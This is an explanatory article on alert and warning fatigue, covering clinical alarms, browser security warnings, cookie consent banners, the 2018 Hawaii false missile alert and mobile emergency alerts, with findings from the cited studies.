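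In April 2024, pharmacists at an eye, ear, nose and throat hospital in Shanghai revised the dosage rule for a nasal spray given to children. Flagged prescriptions for the spray rose from between two and four a month to 3,022 in May, according to Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions*. Over the year, 85% of the spray prescriptions flagged for their dose were not issued as written. The old rule had apparently missed thousands of doses that doctors were willing to change.

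Most warnings have far less effect. Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, cite a review in which clinicians overrode 49% to 96% of alerts. *Using shared clinical decision support to reduce adverse drug events* (2025) gives a median override rate of 87% for drug interaction warnings. In the New York clinics that Ancker and colleagues studied, clinicians typically received about 1,000 interaction and allergy warnings a year and accepted fewer than 1% of them.

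An override may well be the right decision, because the doctor often knows something that is not in the record. Ancker and colleagues accept that many overrides are appropriate, but they had more than a million alerts and could not check each one. *Using shared clinical decision support* describes an academic medical centre where staff received 48 alerts per admission, 92% of which a later review judged clinically insignificant. If doctors there had overridden only those alerts, their override rate would have been 92% and every override would have been correct.

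Doctors do accept warnings that give them new information. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* (2025) covers a warning for patients whose genes make them slow to break down certain common painkillers. Clinicians accepted it 63% of the time overall, but only 40% of the time when the patient had already taken such a painkiller. The acceptance rate in the remaining cases, calculated by subtraction, was 96%.

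### Too many alerts, or too many useless ones

Alert fatigue has two common explanations, which call for different remedies. The overload explanation is that staff have more alerts and other work than they can handle, so they miss or dismiss some important alerts. The learned irrelevance explanation is that staff have learned that a certain kind of alert is rarely worth their time, and would dismiss it even on a quiet day. Simple habituation is another possible explanation.

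Ancker and colleagues looked for signs of these in the records of 112 clinicians, mainly in how they handled reminders about vaccines, screening and other recommended care. With each additional reminder per visit, clinicians were 30% less likely to accept any given one. They were also 10% less likely to accept reminders for every five-percentage-point increase in the share that were repeats, meaning the same reminder to the same clinician about the same patient within a year. The amount of work, measured by patients and visits per year, made no difference.

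Habituation explained the results poorly. If repetition alone wore a reminder out, acceptance should have peaked soon after launch and then fallen. This happened with only one of six new reminders. That reminder concerned flu vaccination, and acceptance may have fallen because patients seen late in the season have often had the vaccine elsewhere. Acceptance of the painkiller warning also stayed between 60% and 66% every year from 2020 to 2024. Ancker and colleagues do cite some evidence for habituation, from a study in which the response rate to alerts about recruiting patients for a clinical trial fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks.

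Ancker and colleagues interpret their results as support for the overload explanation, counting repeated alerts as part of the load. But a repeat takes only a moment to dismiss, so it is less clearly a burden than an alert the clinician has already considered and has little reason to consider again. Clinicians overrode 99.9% of the repeats of drug warnings they had first overridden, and 58% of the repeats of those they had first accepted. Clinicians who received more drug warnings per visit also accepted more reminders, which simple overload does not easily explain.

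Low acceptance may also cause repeats, which would explain some of the link between the two. If a doctor ignores a reminder about a test, the test isn't done and the reminder can appear again at the next visit. Doctors who accept few reminders would then receive more of them, including more repeats.

Staff in the Swedish emergency departments responded more slowly when alarms were more frequent, mainly to the alarms they thought could wait. They normally confirmed severe alarms within 11 seconds and milder ones within 132 seconds. An extra 100 alarms an hour was associated with a delay of about 21 seconds for the milder alarms and less than one second for the severe ones.

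The evidence suggests that staff ignore alerts mainly because they have learned that the alerts are often irrelevant, and that overload makes the problem worse. If a hospital only hired more people, staff would therefore still ignore many warnings.

### Making an alarm sound urgent

Nurses who sort alarms by likely danger need to hear which ones are serious. Designers can vary a sound's pitch, speed, loudness, rhythm and timbre. *On the Role of Auditory Feedback in Robot-Assisted Movement Training after Stroke* cites work by Penelope Sanderson and by Judy Edworthy, two specialists in alarm sounds, to support expressing urgency through pitch, speed or timbre instead of giving each alarm its own melody.

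Faster and higher sounds generally seem more urgent, though not equally to everyone. In *Changes in Psychoacoustic Recognition and Brain Activity by Types of Fire Alarm*, both men and women found a slowly rising whoop very urgent. Young men also tended to rate high-pitched alarms as more urgent than low ones, but young women did not do so consistently. Older people found every alarm less urgent than young people did. Louder alarms attract attention, but on a ward they also wake patients and can drown out other alarms.

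The international standard for medical alarms, IEC 60601-1-8, which makers follow voluntarily, assigns alarms a priority based on how soon staff need to act. Its 2006 version gave each of eight kinds of problem its own melody, with a medium-priority and a high-priority version. *Responding to clinical alarms in unfolding simulated clinical scenarios* (Edworthy, Talbot and Martin, 2025) explains that the melodies were hard to learn because they had the same rhythm, much the same timbre and the same range of notes. *Capturing the attentional response to clinical auditory alarms* (Ferreira, Pereira and colleagues, 2023) describes a test in which only one of 22 medical professionals ever identified every alarm correctly twice in a row. The medium-priority and high-priority versions also sounded about equally urgent.

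The 2020 version splits the alarm into two parts. *Re-Sounding Alarms* explains that the first part signals the priority, with one note for low, three for medium and ten for high. High-priority notes are also shorter and an octave higher than medium-priority ones, and they play in a faster, uneven rhythm. The second part is an everyday sound that identifies the problem, such as a heartbeat for the heart or rattling pills for a drug.

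Edworthy and colleagues had 83 volunteers identify alarms while doing a memory task. Those who heard the new everyday sounds took 2.9 seconds on average, compared with 3.6 seconds for those who heard variants of the old melodies, and made fewer mistakes. Most of the volunteers were young women rather than hospital staff, and Edworthy led the project that designed the new sounds, but earlier studies also favoured everyday sounds.

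A high-priority alarm note can be harder to notice than a medium-priority one. When Ferreira and colleagues played single notes from each alarm among the regular beeps of an oxygen monitor, students reacted faster to the medium-priority note, and their brains responded more strongly to it. A likely reason is that the high-priority note was close in pitch to the beep, while the medium-priority note stood out. The high-priority note was also only a third as long. A real high-priority alarm has ten notes, which should make it easier to notice, but the result shows that how urgent a sound seems depends on what else is sounding in the room.

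When an alarm's urgency does not match the danger, staff lose a quick way to decide what to do first. They may drop something important for a minor problem, or finish what they are doing while a patient deteriorates. According to Edworthy and colleagues, many devices still use one general alarm for different problems. In the first Philadelphia study, most patient alarms also sent the same text message to the nurse's phone, with the room number and the word "monitor", whether the child's heart had stopped or a sensor had slipped.

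Urgent alarms also need to be reasonably accurate. The Philadelphia cameras recorded five alarms for a critical heart rhythm, and all five were false. Nurses in the later study still answered such alarms quickly, which suggests that they consider how serious the problem could be as well as how likely it is to be real. But making other alarms sound just as urgent would probably weaken that response, since staff could no longer tell which alarms signaled the most dangerous conditions.

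### Removing, delaying and ranking alerts

Removing irrelevant alerts helps, but often less than one might hope. Ancker and colleagues cite a children's hospital that retired irrelevant drug warnings, after which the share of warnings that pharmacists overrode fell from 93% to 86%, and the share they accepted doubled. The academic medical centre with 48 alerts per admission cut their number by 75%, and acceptance improved.

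Johansson and colleagues cite studies in which adjusting alarm limits and preparing the skin properly before attaching electrodes cut heart monitor alarms by 9% to 50%. Klopfenstein and colleagues note that nobody has shown that fewer useless alarms mean less fatigue.

Delaying an alarm can filter out brief changes that correct themselves, but it also makes the warning later when the danger is real. One intensive care unit added a ten-second delay to its oxygen alarms, switched off several minor heart-rhythm alarms, turned down the volume of yellow alarms and trained its staff. *Changes in Default Alarm Settings and Standard In-Service are Insufficient* (2016) found that these changes were not enough to improve alarm fatigue. Because the unit made them all together, the effect of the delay alone cannot be determined from this result.

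Another approach is to rank alerts and interrupt people only for the serious ones. The Shanghai hospital used three tiers for the 123,914 prescriptions that its software flagged in 2024:

| Tier | What the doctor had to do | Flagged prescriptions not issued |
|---|---|---|
| Reminder | Nothing | 1% |
| Warning | Change the prescription or give a reason | 54% |
| Mandatory | Change the prescription | 97% |

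The passive reminders had almost no effect. The figures exaggerate the effect of the tiers, though, because the tiers covered different problems. Doctors rarely gave way when a warning concerned their reason for prescribing a drug (2% of these prescriptions did not go out), but often did when it concerned the dose (68%). A doctor is likely to defend a diagnosis more firmly than a number that may be a typing error. Tang and colleagues also measured success by the software's own rules, so their results do not show whether patients were better off.

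Even the middle tier had a weak default. When a doctor gave a reason for keeping a prescription and a pharmacist was online, the pharmacist had 30 seconds to respond. If the time ran out, the software treated the lack of a response as consent and let the prescription through. The time ran out on 295 of the 1,384 prescriptions sent for review, and 221 of those (about one in six of the total) went out.

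Alerts also work better when they concern what the person is doing at that moment, such as a dose warning that appears while a doctor is entering the dose. In *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* (2026), staff described quickly dismissing alerts that appeared when they opened a patient's record for some other purpose.

### Giving people a way to check

Staff might also ignore fewer alarms if they could quickly check which ones were true. *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms* (Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek, 2014) describes four experiments in Berlin that tested this with 256 people, mostly students. Participants ran a simulated chemical plant in which a red light marked containers as faulty and a green light marked them as sound. They had to decide whether to send each container back while doing arithmetic to order supplies.

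For every participant, the detector caught 80% of faulty containers and wrongly flagged 40% of sound ones. The experimenters changed only how many containers were faulty, which made the share of red lights that were correct range from 10% to 90%. Participants learned these odds in advance. They earned two points for each correct decision about a container, lost two for each wrong one and earned 1.5 for each correct order.

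In the first experiment, participants had no way to check whether a red light was true. They acted on about 16% of the red lights when only 10% were true. Of the 35 participants whose red lights were true half the time or less, 16 ignored more than 90% of them. This was the cry-wolf effect, but it was also a sensible way to score points, since a miss lost no more points than a false alarm. Another 16 responded to some red lights and not others, although they couldn't tell which were true.

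In the second experiment, participants could open an image that showed for certain whether the container was faulty. Checking the image took about eight seconds, during which they could not work on the orders. This time, participants checked most red lights, even when nine in ten were false, and nobody ignored nearly all of them. Participants with the least reliable alarm made the right decision after 98% of red lights, compared with 82% for those whose alarm was right 70% of the time, because the latter more often acted without checking.

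All this checking took time that participants could have spent ordering supplies. At the pace of the first experiment, eight seconds of ordering earned a little over one point. When 10% of red lights were true, checking one instead of ignoring it gained only 0.4 points on average, because it turned a two-point loss into a two-point gain one time in ten. Participants checked anyway, perhaps because missing a fault in a chemical plant felt worse than losing two points. An experiment by Wiczorek and Meyer suggests that such feelings matter. Students using an aid prone to false alarms rechecked blurred images far more often when the task was called cancer screening than when it was called sorting tissue.

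People checked only slightly less in the third experiment, where a check took about 14 seconds. Workload had a bigger effect. When participants in the fourth experiment had a third task to do, those who saw red lights that were true 10% of the time went back to ignoring most of them. Among those whose red lights were true 30% of the time, checking was still the most common response.

The experiments help connect the two explanations for alert fatigue. People learned that most alarms were false, but they ignored them only when they could not check them or had too much else to do. On a ward, checking usually means walking to the room. In the later Philadelphia study, nurses with one patient responded in 3.5 minutes, while those with more than two took 10.6 minutes. A phone message that included the heart rate and a few seconds of the trace might let a nurse check from the corridor, though nobody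 in these studies tried it.

Where checking is impossible, Manzey and colleagues suggest alarms that indicate how likely the danger is, which have improved decisions in other experiments. Where missing a danger would have very serious consequences, they recommend firm orders to respond to every alarm, as airlines do for pilots' collision-avoidance alarms. Such orders suit an alarm that seldom sounds, but a nurse with two beds in the standard Berlin units would have had to respond about every six minutes, day and night.

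## Browser security warnings and cookie consent prompts

A nurse can leave an alarm ringing, but many computer prompts block the screen until the user clicks something. One button usually lets users continue what they were doing, and they learn to press it. In *Trained to accept?*, Böhme and Köpsell (2010) tested how much this response depends on what the prompt looks like.

Böhme and Köpsell showed a consent dialog to 80,000 users of an online privacy tool, in twelve versions that differed in features such as the politeness of the request and the wording of the buttons. People were less likely to consent when the dialog asked politely or when the button text indicated that the decision was voluntary. Earlier findings in social psychology had suggested that politeness would have the opposite effect. People accepted the dialog more readily the more it resembled an end-user licence agreement,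 the terms people must accept before installing a program. Böhme and Köpsell also recorded how long people took to answer and whether they opened the online help, to distinguish considered answers from automatic ones. They concluded that licence agreements had probably taught people to accept whatever looked like one.

The experiment varied the dialog but not users' past experience, so the explanation involving licence agreements is an inference. Some users may have realised from the voluntary wording that they could refuse, while others may have thought they had to accept to use the tool. Either way, users who had made a particular effort to protect their privacy answered the same request differently depending on how it looked.

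### How attention falls and recovers

People start to habituate to a warning almost at once. In *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain*, Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues scanned the brains of people looking at security warnings. Activity in visual areas dropped sharply the second time a warning appeared, and fell further with later repeats.

In 2018 Vance, Jenkins and colleagues, in *Tuning Out Security Warnings*, tracked habituation to warnings over a working week. Fifteen people lay in a scanner at the same time each day for five consecutive days and rated the seriousness of 40 warnings, each shown four times a day. Half of the warnings always looked the same. The other half were "polymorphic", which meant that their appearance changed between showings. One showing had an added symbol, one had a red background, one jiggled and one zoomed in. The researchers also included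 new pictures of ordinary software every day so that they could distinguish habituation from tiredness.

Eye tracking showed that a participant's gaze came to rest on each picture an average of 9.1 times on the first day and 7.35 times on the fifth. Within a day, the count fell by about 0.25 with each repeat, or roughly 0.76 between the first showing and the fourth. By the next morning it had risen by 0.37, about half of the loss, so participants started most days paying a little less attention than the day before. Brain scans also showed recovery on the second, third and fourth days, but no significant recovery on the fifth.

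Changing a warning's appearance modestly slowed the loss of eye fixations, by about a third within a day and a fifth over the week. Participants saw 160 warnings a day in a scanner and had no decisions to make, so Vance and colleagues ran a second experiment on people's own phones.

### Three weeks in a false app store

The researchers built an app store and told students that somebody else ran it. On each of 15 weekdays, the students had to download, try out and rank three apps from a choice of ten. A warning before each download listed the permissions the app requested. Most of the possible permissions were harmless, such as changing the wallpaper, but the instructions prohibited installing any app that requested one of these four: charging the user's credit card, deleting photos, recording sound at any time and selling browsing data. The students had to pass a quiz on the forbidden permissions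 before they could start.

The 102 students who stayed for at least half of the experiment saw fewer than five warnings a day on average. The table shows what share of apps with a forbidden permission these students rejected.

| Warning | At the start | After three weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Always looked the same | 87% | 55% |
| Changed its appearance | 87% | 76% |

The students still knew which permissions were dangerous. In a survey at the end, they rated their concern about the forbidden ones at 6 out of 7 on average, and about the harmless ones at 2. More than a third of the warnings listed a forbidden permission, so they were relevant more often than monitor alarms on a hospital ward usually are.

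Habituation may not explain the whole decline. The apps were safe, so nothing bad happened to students who broke the rule, and they may have concluded that the warnings did not matter. They may also have become bored with the task. But these conditions were the same for both groups. Both also started at 87%, so changing warnings were not more persuasive from the outset. The 21-point gap at the end is therefore good evidence that keeping the warnings the same made students less likely to follow the rule. The 11-point fall among students with changing warnings could be due to habituation, the lack of consequences or boredom.

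Here too, the odds that a student would reject a forbidden app were higher after a day or more without warnings. They about doubled, but the estimate is imprecise, and the true effect could be anything from nothing to a fivefold increase. Changing the warnings' appearance did not significantly speed up recovery in either experiment.

The study also lasted only three weeks, and people use a browser or phone for much longer. The researchers drew on 16 versions of the warning and rotated them every four days, but people might eventually get used to these too. A warning with no fixed appearance could also be easier for a criminal to imitate.

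### Carry-over to warnings people have never seen

Habituation to frequent notifications can carry over to a security warning that people have not seen before. *The Fog of Warnings* (Vance, Eargle and colleagues, 2019) reports an online experiment in which people who had become habituated to a frequent, harmless notification paid less attention to a security warning that appeared only once, and heeded it less often. The effect depended on how similar the two looked, and the paper attributes it to this similarity rather than to fatigue.

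A follow-up under nearly the same title, *The Fog of Warnings* (2025), reports two field experiments and another brain-imaging experiment. Making warnings look different from notifications, or require a different response, reduced the carry-over. The paper argues that carry-over is unconscious, so it can affect people who could easily tell a warning from a notification if asked. If so, training staff to recognise dangerous prompts would not be enough. A person who approves an AI agent's routine requests all day could approve the first dangerous one just as quickly.

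These experiments make Böhme and Köpsell's explanation more plausible, since they show directly that a response learned from one kind of message can transfer to another. Some older studies summarised by Vance and colleagues also support it. In 2009 Sunshine and others observed that people remembered how they had answered earlier warnings and gave the same answer to new ones, even when the risk was different. In a 2013 experiment by Bravo-Lillo and others, participants saw a dialog many times in quick succession before its text changed, and only 14% noticed the change immediately.

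### Browser warnings that people heed

Laboratory results like these had given security warnings a bad reputation. In *Alice in Warningland* (2013), Akhawe and Felt used data from Mozilla Firefox and Google Chrome to study how people responded to more than 25 million real warnings. Malware and phishing warnings appear when a site may install harmful software or steal passwords. SSL warnings appear when the browser cannot confirm that its connection to a site is secure. The table shows how often users continued to the site despite the warning. The figure for Chrome's SSL warning comes from *Chrome Users More Likely To Ignore Security Warnings*, a Dark Reading news report on the study.

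| Warning | Firefox | Chrome |
|---|---|---|
| Malware and phishing | 10% | 25% |
| SSL | 33% | 70% |

People turned back at most malware and phishing warnings in both browsers. This is compatible with the habituation experiments, because most people seldom see these warnings, and they fill the page instead of popping up like a notification. SSL warnings, by contrast, often result from a harmless fault, such as a certificate that the site's owner forgot to renew, so a user who clicks through may well be right. As with overrides in hospitals, researchers cannot tell from the number of click-throughs how many were mistakes.

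Chrome users ignored SSL warnings about twice as often as Firefox users, although both faced the same kind of problem. This gap is harder to attribute to good judgement. The browsers may attract different people, but their warnings also had different designs.

Google later redesigned Chrome's SSL warning to help people understand the danger and to get more of them to turn back. Neither the new text nor the other warnings that Google's researchers tested achieved the first aim. But the designers also used visual cues that favoured the safe choice, and the share of people who heeded the warning rose by nearly 30 percentage points in a field experiment. Google then released the new design to all users in Chrome 37.

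Ignoring warnings is therefore not inevitable, but the redesign succeeded without making people better informed. It probably worked partly by steering quick, poorly informed clicks towards the safer option. Google did this because it wanted people to turn back, but a website that earns money from tracking its visitors can use the same technique to get them to accept tracking.

### What the layout of a cookie banner does

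Cookies are small files that a website stores on a visitor's device, for example to keep them logged in or to track them across sites for advertising. The Capitol Forum's *EU Cookie Banner Cleanup Plan Faces Conflicting Pushback* traces cookie banners to the ePrivacy Directive, a 2002 EU law that let websites use cookies only if they gave people clear information. The law later required consent for most cookies. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, took effect in May 2018. By the following year, according to *(Un)informed Consent* (2019), more than 60% of popular websites in Europe displayed cookie notices, and users had quickly grown tired of them.

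The law left much of the layout to the websites, and layout has a large effect on whether people consent. In one field experiment, researchers tested eight common designs on 40 people. Consent rose by 22 to 23 percentage points when the first page of the notice had no opt-out button. It fell by 8 to 20 points when the first page offered more detailed choices. Using a barrier that blocked the page instead of a banner had no effect on people's choices.

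Farronato, Fradkin and Lin (2024), in *Data Sharing and Website Competition*, used a browser extension that randomly changed the design of consent notices during people's normal browsing. Hiding the other options behind an additional click was the most effective of the manipulative designs they tried, often called dark patterns, which agrees with the smaller experiment. People can still refuse under this design, but many don't take the extra step.

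Even without dark patterns, people in the extension experiment accepted all cookies more than half of the time. The privacy group noyb blames people's frustration with banners mostly on misleading designs. Better designs would reduce the number of people who agree, but the experiment suggests that many would still click "accept". Some of them may not mind the cookies, and others may click it because that has always made the banner disappear, but the number of acceptances doesn't show how many people are in each group.

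Machuletz and Böhme (2019), in *Multiple Purposes, Multiple Problems*, tested consent dialogs on 150 university students in two countries and asked them about their choices afterwards. Students who saw a default button, which presents one answer as the obvious one, agreed to cookies for more purposes than the control group. They were also worse at recalling what they had agreed to, regretted it more often and found the dialog more deceptive. Some of the regret may have come from thinking about the choice for the first time when the researchers asked, but that would suggest they had not thought about it when they clicked.

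### How a prompt becomes routine

Habituation explains why people stop looking at a prompt. They click "accept" rather than another option out of habit, repeating the action automatically because it has worked before. As they pay less attention to the text, they also become quicker and more likely to click it away.

Cookie banners are almost ideal for teaching such a habit. People meet them on many websites, when they are trying to read or buy something. Accepting brings up the page at once, while refusing often takes longer. Neither answer has a consequence that people can easily see, so they never learn from a bad choice. The students in the Berlin life-support experiment did learn, when their alarm stayed red. Each website also asks separately, and its owner has no reason to save visitors' attention for other websites. The legal requirement was based on the assumption that people would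 weigh each request, but it led to so many requests that they became less likely to do so.

The studies tested different parts of the process:

| What changes | Who tested it |
|---|---|
| People look less at a repeated prompt | Anderson and colleagues; Vance and colleagues, in the five-day scans |
| They approve things that they know they should refuse | Vance and colleagues, in the app store |
| They give the same response to new prompts that look similar | *The Fog of Warnings*, in both versions; Böhme and Köpsell, less directly |
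| They lose track of what they have agreed to | Machuletz and Böhme |
| The click becomes the normal thing to do, and nobody questions it | None of them |

The browser counts and layout experiments cover the end of this sequence. They measured how people respond to familiar kinds of prompts and how layout changes that response, but they did not follow anyone from a first encounter to a settled habit. The order in the table is therefore a reasonable reconstruction from data on different people and prompts. Someone who never read the first banner could skip several steps.

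Normalisation, in the last row, often involves other people, as when a parent shows a child how to dismiss the banner. The experiments tested people one at a time, so they could not detect this. A child who learns the click this way may never pay attention to the banner, so a remedy meant to slow habituation would come too late.

### Proposals to reduce cookie banners

The European Commission proposed changes to the cookie rules in November 2025, as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing, the Commission acknowledged "consent fatigue and the proliferation of cookie banners" in the proposal. Under the plan, people could have stored their preferences once on their own device. The browser would then have sent those preferences to each website automatically, and websites would have had to respect them.

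On 21 October 2026, the EU's member states agreed on a text that drops the automatic signal (Rijo, 2026, *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks*). Websites would need no consent for six purposes, including counting visitors and measuring advertisements that depend only on the page a person is reading. After a refusal, a website would have to wait at least four months before asking again.

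None of this is law yet. The European Parliament must first adopt its own position and then negotiate a final text with the member states. KIberblick's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026) reports that Parliament is likely to adopt its position in February 2027.

The exemptions would help if they let websites that only count their visitors drop the banner. With fewer pointless prompts, people should become less habituated and carry less of that habit over to the prompts that remain. Websites that depend on targeted advertising would still have to ask, though, and they have the strongest reason to steer the answer. The four-month wait would remove one incentive to give in, since a website could no longer ask on every visit until the person accepts. But someone who refuses cookies on 50 websites they use regularly could still face 150 prompts a year.

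An automatic signal would have gone further by replacing hundreds of hurried clicks with one decision that people could make when they had time to think. But many people never open their browser's settings, so the outcome for them would depend on the default, and therefore on whoever could set it.

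## Emergency alerts on mobile phones

On 13 January 2018, a click on an on-screen prompt sent a false alert of an incoming ballistic missile to phones, televisions and radios across Hawaii. The alert told people to take shelter at once and ended with "THIS IS NOT A DRILL." The state took 38 minutes to correct it over the same channels, according to the *Report and Recommendations on Hawaii Emergency Management Agency* (2018) by the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates US broadcasters and phone networks.

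### The drill and the menu

According to the timeline Wiley gave the FCC in *False Emergency Alert in Hawaii* (2018), the night supervisor at the state's emergency agency decided to run an unannounced missile drill during the 8 a.m. shift change, because staff would find it hard to respond well then. The incoming supervisor thought the drill was only for the night staff and was not in position to supervise the day staff.

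At 8:05 the night supervisor phoned the warning officers, pretending to be the US military's Pacific Command, and played a recording. It began and ended with "exercise, exercise, exercise", as the script required. In between, it used wording meant for a real attack, including "this is not a drill".

The officer at the alert terminal opened a drop-down menu that listed test and live alerts together. According to the state's own inquiry, *False Ballistic Missile Alert Investigation for January 13, 2018* (Oliveira, 2018), one entry sent a test missile alert within the agency and another sent a missile alert to the public. The officer chose the second, and a prompt appeared: "Are you sure that you want to send this Alert?" The officer clicked "yes", and a minute later the alert sounded on the officer's own phone.

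Under the drill checklist, staff were supposed to simulate most steps, such as sounding the sirens and closing the building's steel doors, but actually use the alert software. Only the menu entry they chose determined whether they ran a drill or sent a public warning.

No rule required a second person to approve the alert, and nobody further along could stop it. McGinnis (2018) told a Senate committee in *Hawaii False Missile Alert* that phone companies and broadcasters have no discretion to question whether an alert is accurate. Most stations' equipment passed this one on within seconds. Some stations had not set their equipment to forward such messages automatically, but McGinnis expected them to change this, which would help both true and false warnings spread.

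### Why the prompt could not catch the error

On the day of the alert, Hawaii's governor said an "employee pushed the wrong button" (Fortune, *Hawaii Missile Alert Was Caused by Human Error, Officials Say*, 2018). Seventeen days later, when the state released its findings, Civil Beat's *Hawaii Fires Man Who Sent Out False Missile Alert* (2018) still described an "errant click".

The officer gave a different account in a written statement to the agency, reporting that they had heard "this is not a drill" but not "exercise" and had believed the threat was real. The FCC accepted this account in its final report, according to the Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *FCC's final report on false missile alert cites human error* (2018).

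There was some reason to doubt the officer's account. The officer refused to speak to the FCC, and Wiley had earlier said that investigators could not fully judge the account. The officer had correctly remembered the words "this is not a drill", but that is weak evidence, because someone who heard those words could still have chosen the wrong menu entry by accident. The account is better supported by colleagues, who told Oliveira that the officer had confused drills with real events at least twice before.

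If the officer did believe a missile was coming, the prompt could not have worked. It could catch only a slip, where people do something they did not mean to do, and the officer would have meant to send the alert, mistakenly believing the threat was real.

The prompt was poor protection even against slips, because it used the same words for tests and live alerts and did not repeat the text of the message. Staff had successfully practised the missile checklist 26 times, and "yes" was the right answer whenever they sent a test. As in the experiments on computer warnings, people can easily stop reading a prompt that never changes and always gets the same answer.

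Oliveira recommended a prompt that named the action: "Are you sure you want to send a 'Real World Ballistic Missile Alert'". This would probably stop someone who had picked the wrong line in the menu, but someone who thought a missile was minutes away would click "yes".

A prompt can catch a mistaken belief only if it supplies a fact that the person lacks. For example, the supervisor could register each drill in the software before starting it. The prompt could then show that a missile drill began at 8:05, that this alert would go to the public, and that a colleague must confirm the attack is real. Blocking live alerts during drills would be more dangerous, because a real attack could happen during one. Making the officer type what the caller had said would not have helped, since the officer would presumably have typed "this is not a drill".

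A second person can also supply the missing fact. McGinnis argued that a second sign-off would have prevented the alert, because only this officer thought the attack was real. Hawaii now requires two officers to approve every alert and every test.

Requiring a second officer's approval is the most convincing remedy for what went wrong, and it should take only seconds if both officers are at their posts. But it works only if the second officer assesses the decision independently. The recording misled one person who heard it, and a more confusing one could mislead two. Officers who routinely approve tests together may also come to approve live alerts just as automatically. Requiring the second approval only for live alerts would keep it unusual, and both officers would then know from the request that they were not in a drill. The FCC nevertheless recommended it for tests as well, which lets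 staff practise the procedure they would use in an attack.

Other agencies had stronger protection against slips. Wiley found that they commonly kept live alerts behind a separate login or in a separate program, and that other alert software marked tests with colours or watermarks.

### The missing all-clear

The false alert went out two minutes after the drill call because its text was ready in the menu, but the menu had no entry for announcing a false alarm.

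At 8:12 the agency cancelled the alert, after a colleague took over the officer's mouse. Cancelling stopped further transmission, but it did not remove the message from phones that had already shown it or send a notice that the danger was over. The agency posted a correction on Facebook and Twitter at 8:20. The governor could not share it until 8:24 because he did not know his Twitter password.

Staff also wrongly thought they had to consult the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) before sending a correction to phones. They began discussing their options at 8:27. Once they reached FEMA, the two agencies agreed within 45 seconds on which category of message to use. The correction went out at 8:45.

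The agency's planners had noticed that the checklist needed an all-clear. Staff could have raised the problem during three exercises in December, but their formal review afterwards did not mention it. They had practised warning people quickly but had not planned for a mistaken alert. Hawaii has since added a ready-made false-alarm message.

### One sound for different dangers

In the US, cell towers broadcast Wireless Emergency Alerts to compatible phones in an area, without using a list of phone numbers. The phones play a harsh tone and vibrate, but FEMA's *Integrated Public Alert & Warning System (IPAWS) 2023 National Test FAQs* (2023) cautions that people who have turned off their phone's sound or vibration may not notice.

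RAND's *Alerting the Nation* (2024) lists four kinds of alert: national alerts, warnings of imminent threats such as floods, public safety messages, and Amber Alerts about abducted children. All are on by default. Users can switch off everything except national alerts, which the government has never sent outside tests, according to the Congressional Research Service (2025).

An Amber Alert and a flood warning reach a phone with the same sound. In July 2025, Alice Claiborne was staying beside the Guadalupe River in Texas when her phone sounded a flash flood warning after one in the morning. CBS News Texas' *Too many Amber Alerts may be causing "notification fatigue"* reports that she had just fed her baby and ignored it. "The first two times, I just thought it was an Amber Alert," she said. Her family survived, but the water cut off their way out for days. The flood killed more than 100 people,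 though nobody knows how many had ignored an alert.

Her guess was reasonable in Texas. The state issued 54 Amber Alerts in 2024, about one a week and more than a quarter of the national total, according to CBS News Texas' *The Amber Alert has a problem*. California came second with 16. Texas also sent more than half of its alerts to the entire state, although most children in Amber Alerts are found within 50 miles of where they were last seen. A circle with a 50-mile radius covers about 3% of Texas. Most people who receive a statewide alert can do nothing about it, much as most correct heart-rate alarms in a hospital require no action from nurses.

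In the Berlin chemical plant experiments, people usually checked doubtful alarms when they could. Reading a phone screen is even easier, but Claiborne had little reason to do it if she expected only a message about a child far away.

Amber Alerts help recover missing children, so sending fewer could reduce recoveries. The National Center for Missing and Exploited Children found that 29% of the children in 2024 alerts were recovered because someone saw the alert.

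Claiborne has suggested giving Amber Alerts a different sound. People would then hear the harsh tone only when they might be in danger themselves. The hospital research on urgent sounds supports the change, provided that people can easily tell the two sounds apart. France already varies the sound with the danger. Douvinet, Cain and Jaffrezic (2026), in *Désactiver les alertes d'urgence sans fil*, explain that French "extreme" alerts use a strident sound, "severe" alerts use one that the user chooses, and lesser warnings are silent.

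A gentler sound would also make it easier for someone near the abduction to miss the alert. Sending Amber Alerts to smaller areas avoids that problem, but if the abductor has driven further than expected, people near them may not receive the alert.

### Who switches alerts off

A nurse who ignores one alarm still hears the next, but a phone user can turn off a whole category of alerts by changing a setting once. The user may then forget about the change, which still applies when they travel. Sutton (2025), in *Effective Alerts and Warnings*, told Congress that someone who turns alerts off because of a badly judged message in one state will also miss emergency alerts in another.

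Phones don't confirm that an alert has arrived, so researchers have to ask people whether they received it. *Do Wireless Emergency Alerts Really Reach the Public?*, The Alerting Authority's interview with Andrew Parker and Rachel Steratore, describes a survey they worked on at RAND, a research organisation, after the national test of 4 October 2023. The team questioned more than 80,000 people within hours of the test. It had told them in advance to expect a survey so that they would answer while their memories were fresh. Among adults with a working mobile phone, 91% reported receiving the test.

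Douvinet and colleagues report that about 17% of respondents had switched off alerts. The share was below 5% in six states and highest in Texas, where 29.5% had switched off at least one type. Texans most often switched off Amber Alerts, but they also opted out of weather and other danger warnings at higher rates than people elsewhere. These figures depend on people knowing their own settings, and a third of adults had never heard of the alert system. The opt-outs did not affect the 91% figure, because nobody can switch off the national alert used in the test.

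In a second interview, The Alerting Authority's *Do Alerts Really Work?*, Parker pointed out that alerts on Apple phones include a button that leads to the settings for switching alerts off. Opt-out rates were higher on those phones. The button could well contribute, since people see it just when the noise has annoyed or woken them, but Apple users may also differ from other phone users.

People who got their phones through subsidy programmes reported opting out almost three times as often as others. They were slightly more likely to have received the test, so poor equipment does not explain the difference. Younger adults also opted out more often. Steratore suggested that they may be more comfortable changing phone settings, or may find alerts from an unfamiliar system less useful.

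### Whether frequent alerts cause opting out

Sutton and Wood (2025), in *Opting Out*, distinguish over-alerting from warning fatigue. Over-alerting means people receive too many messages, or ones that seem irrelevant or poorly written. Warning fatigue is the resulting strain, including fear, stress and tiredness from repeatedly deciding whether to act. People may then become less sensitive to alerts, complain or opt out.

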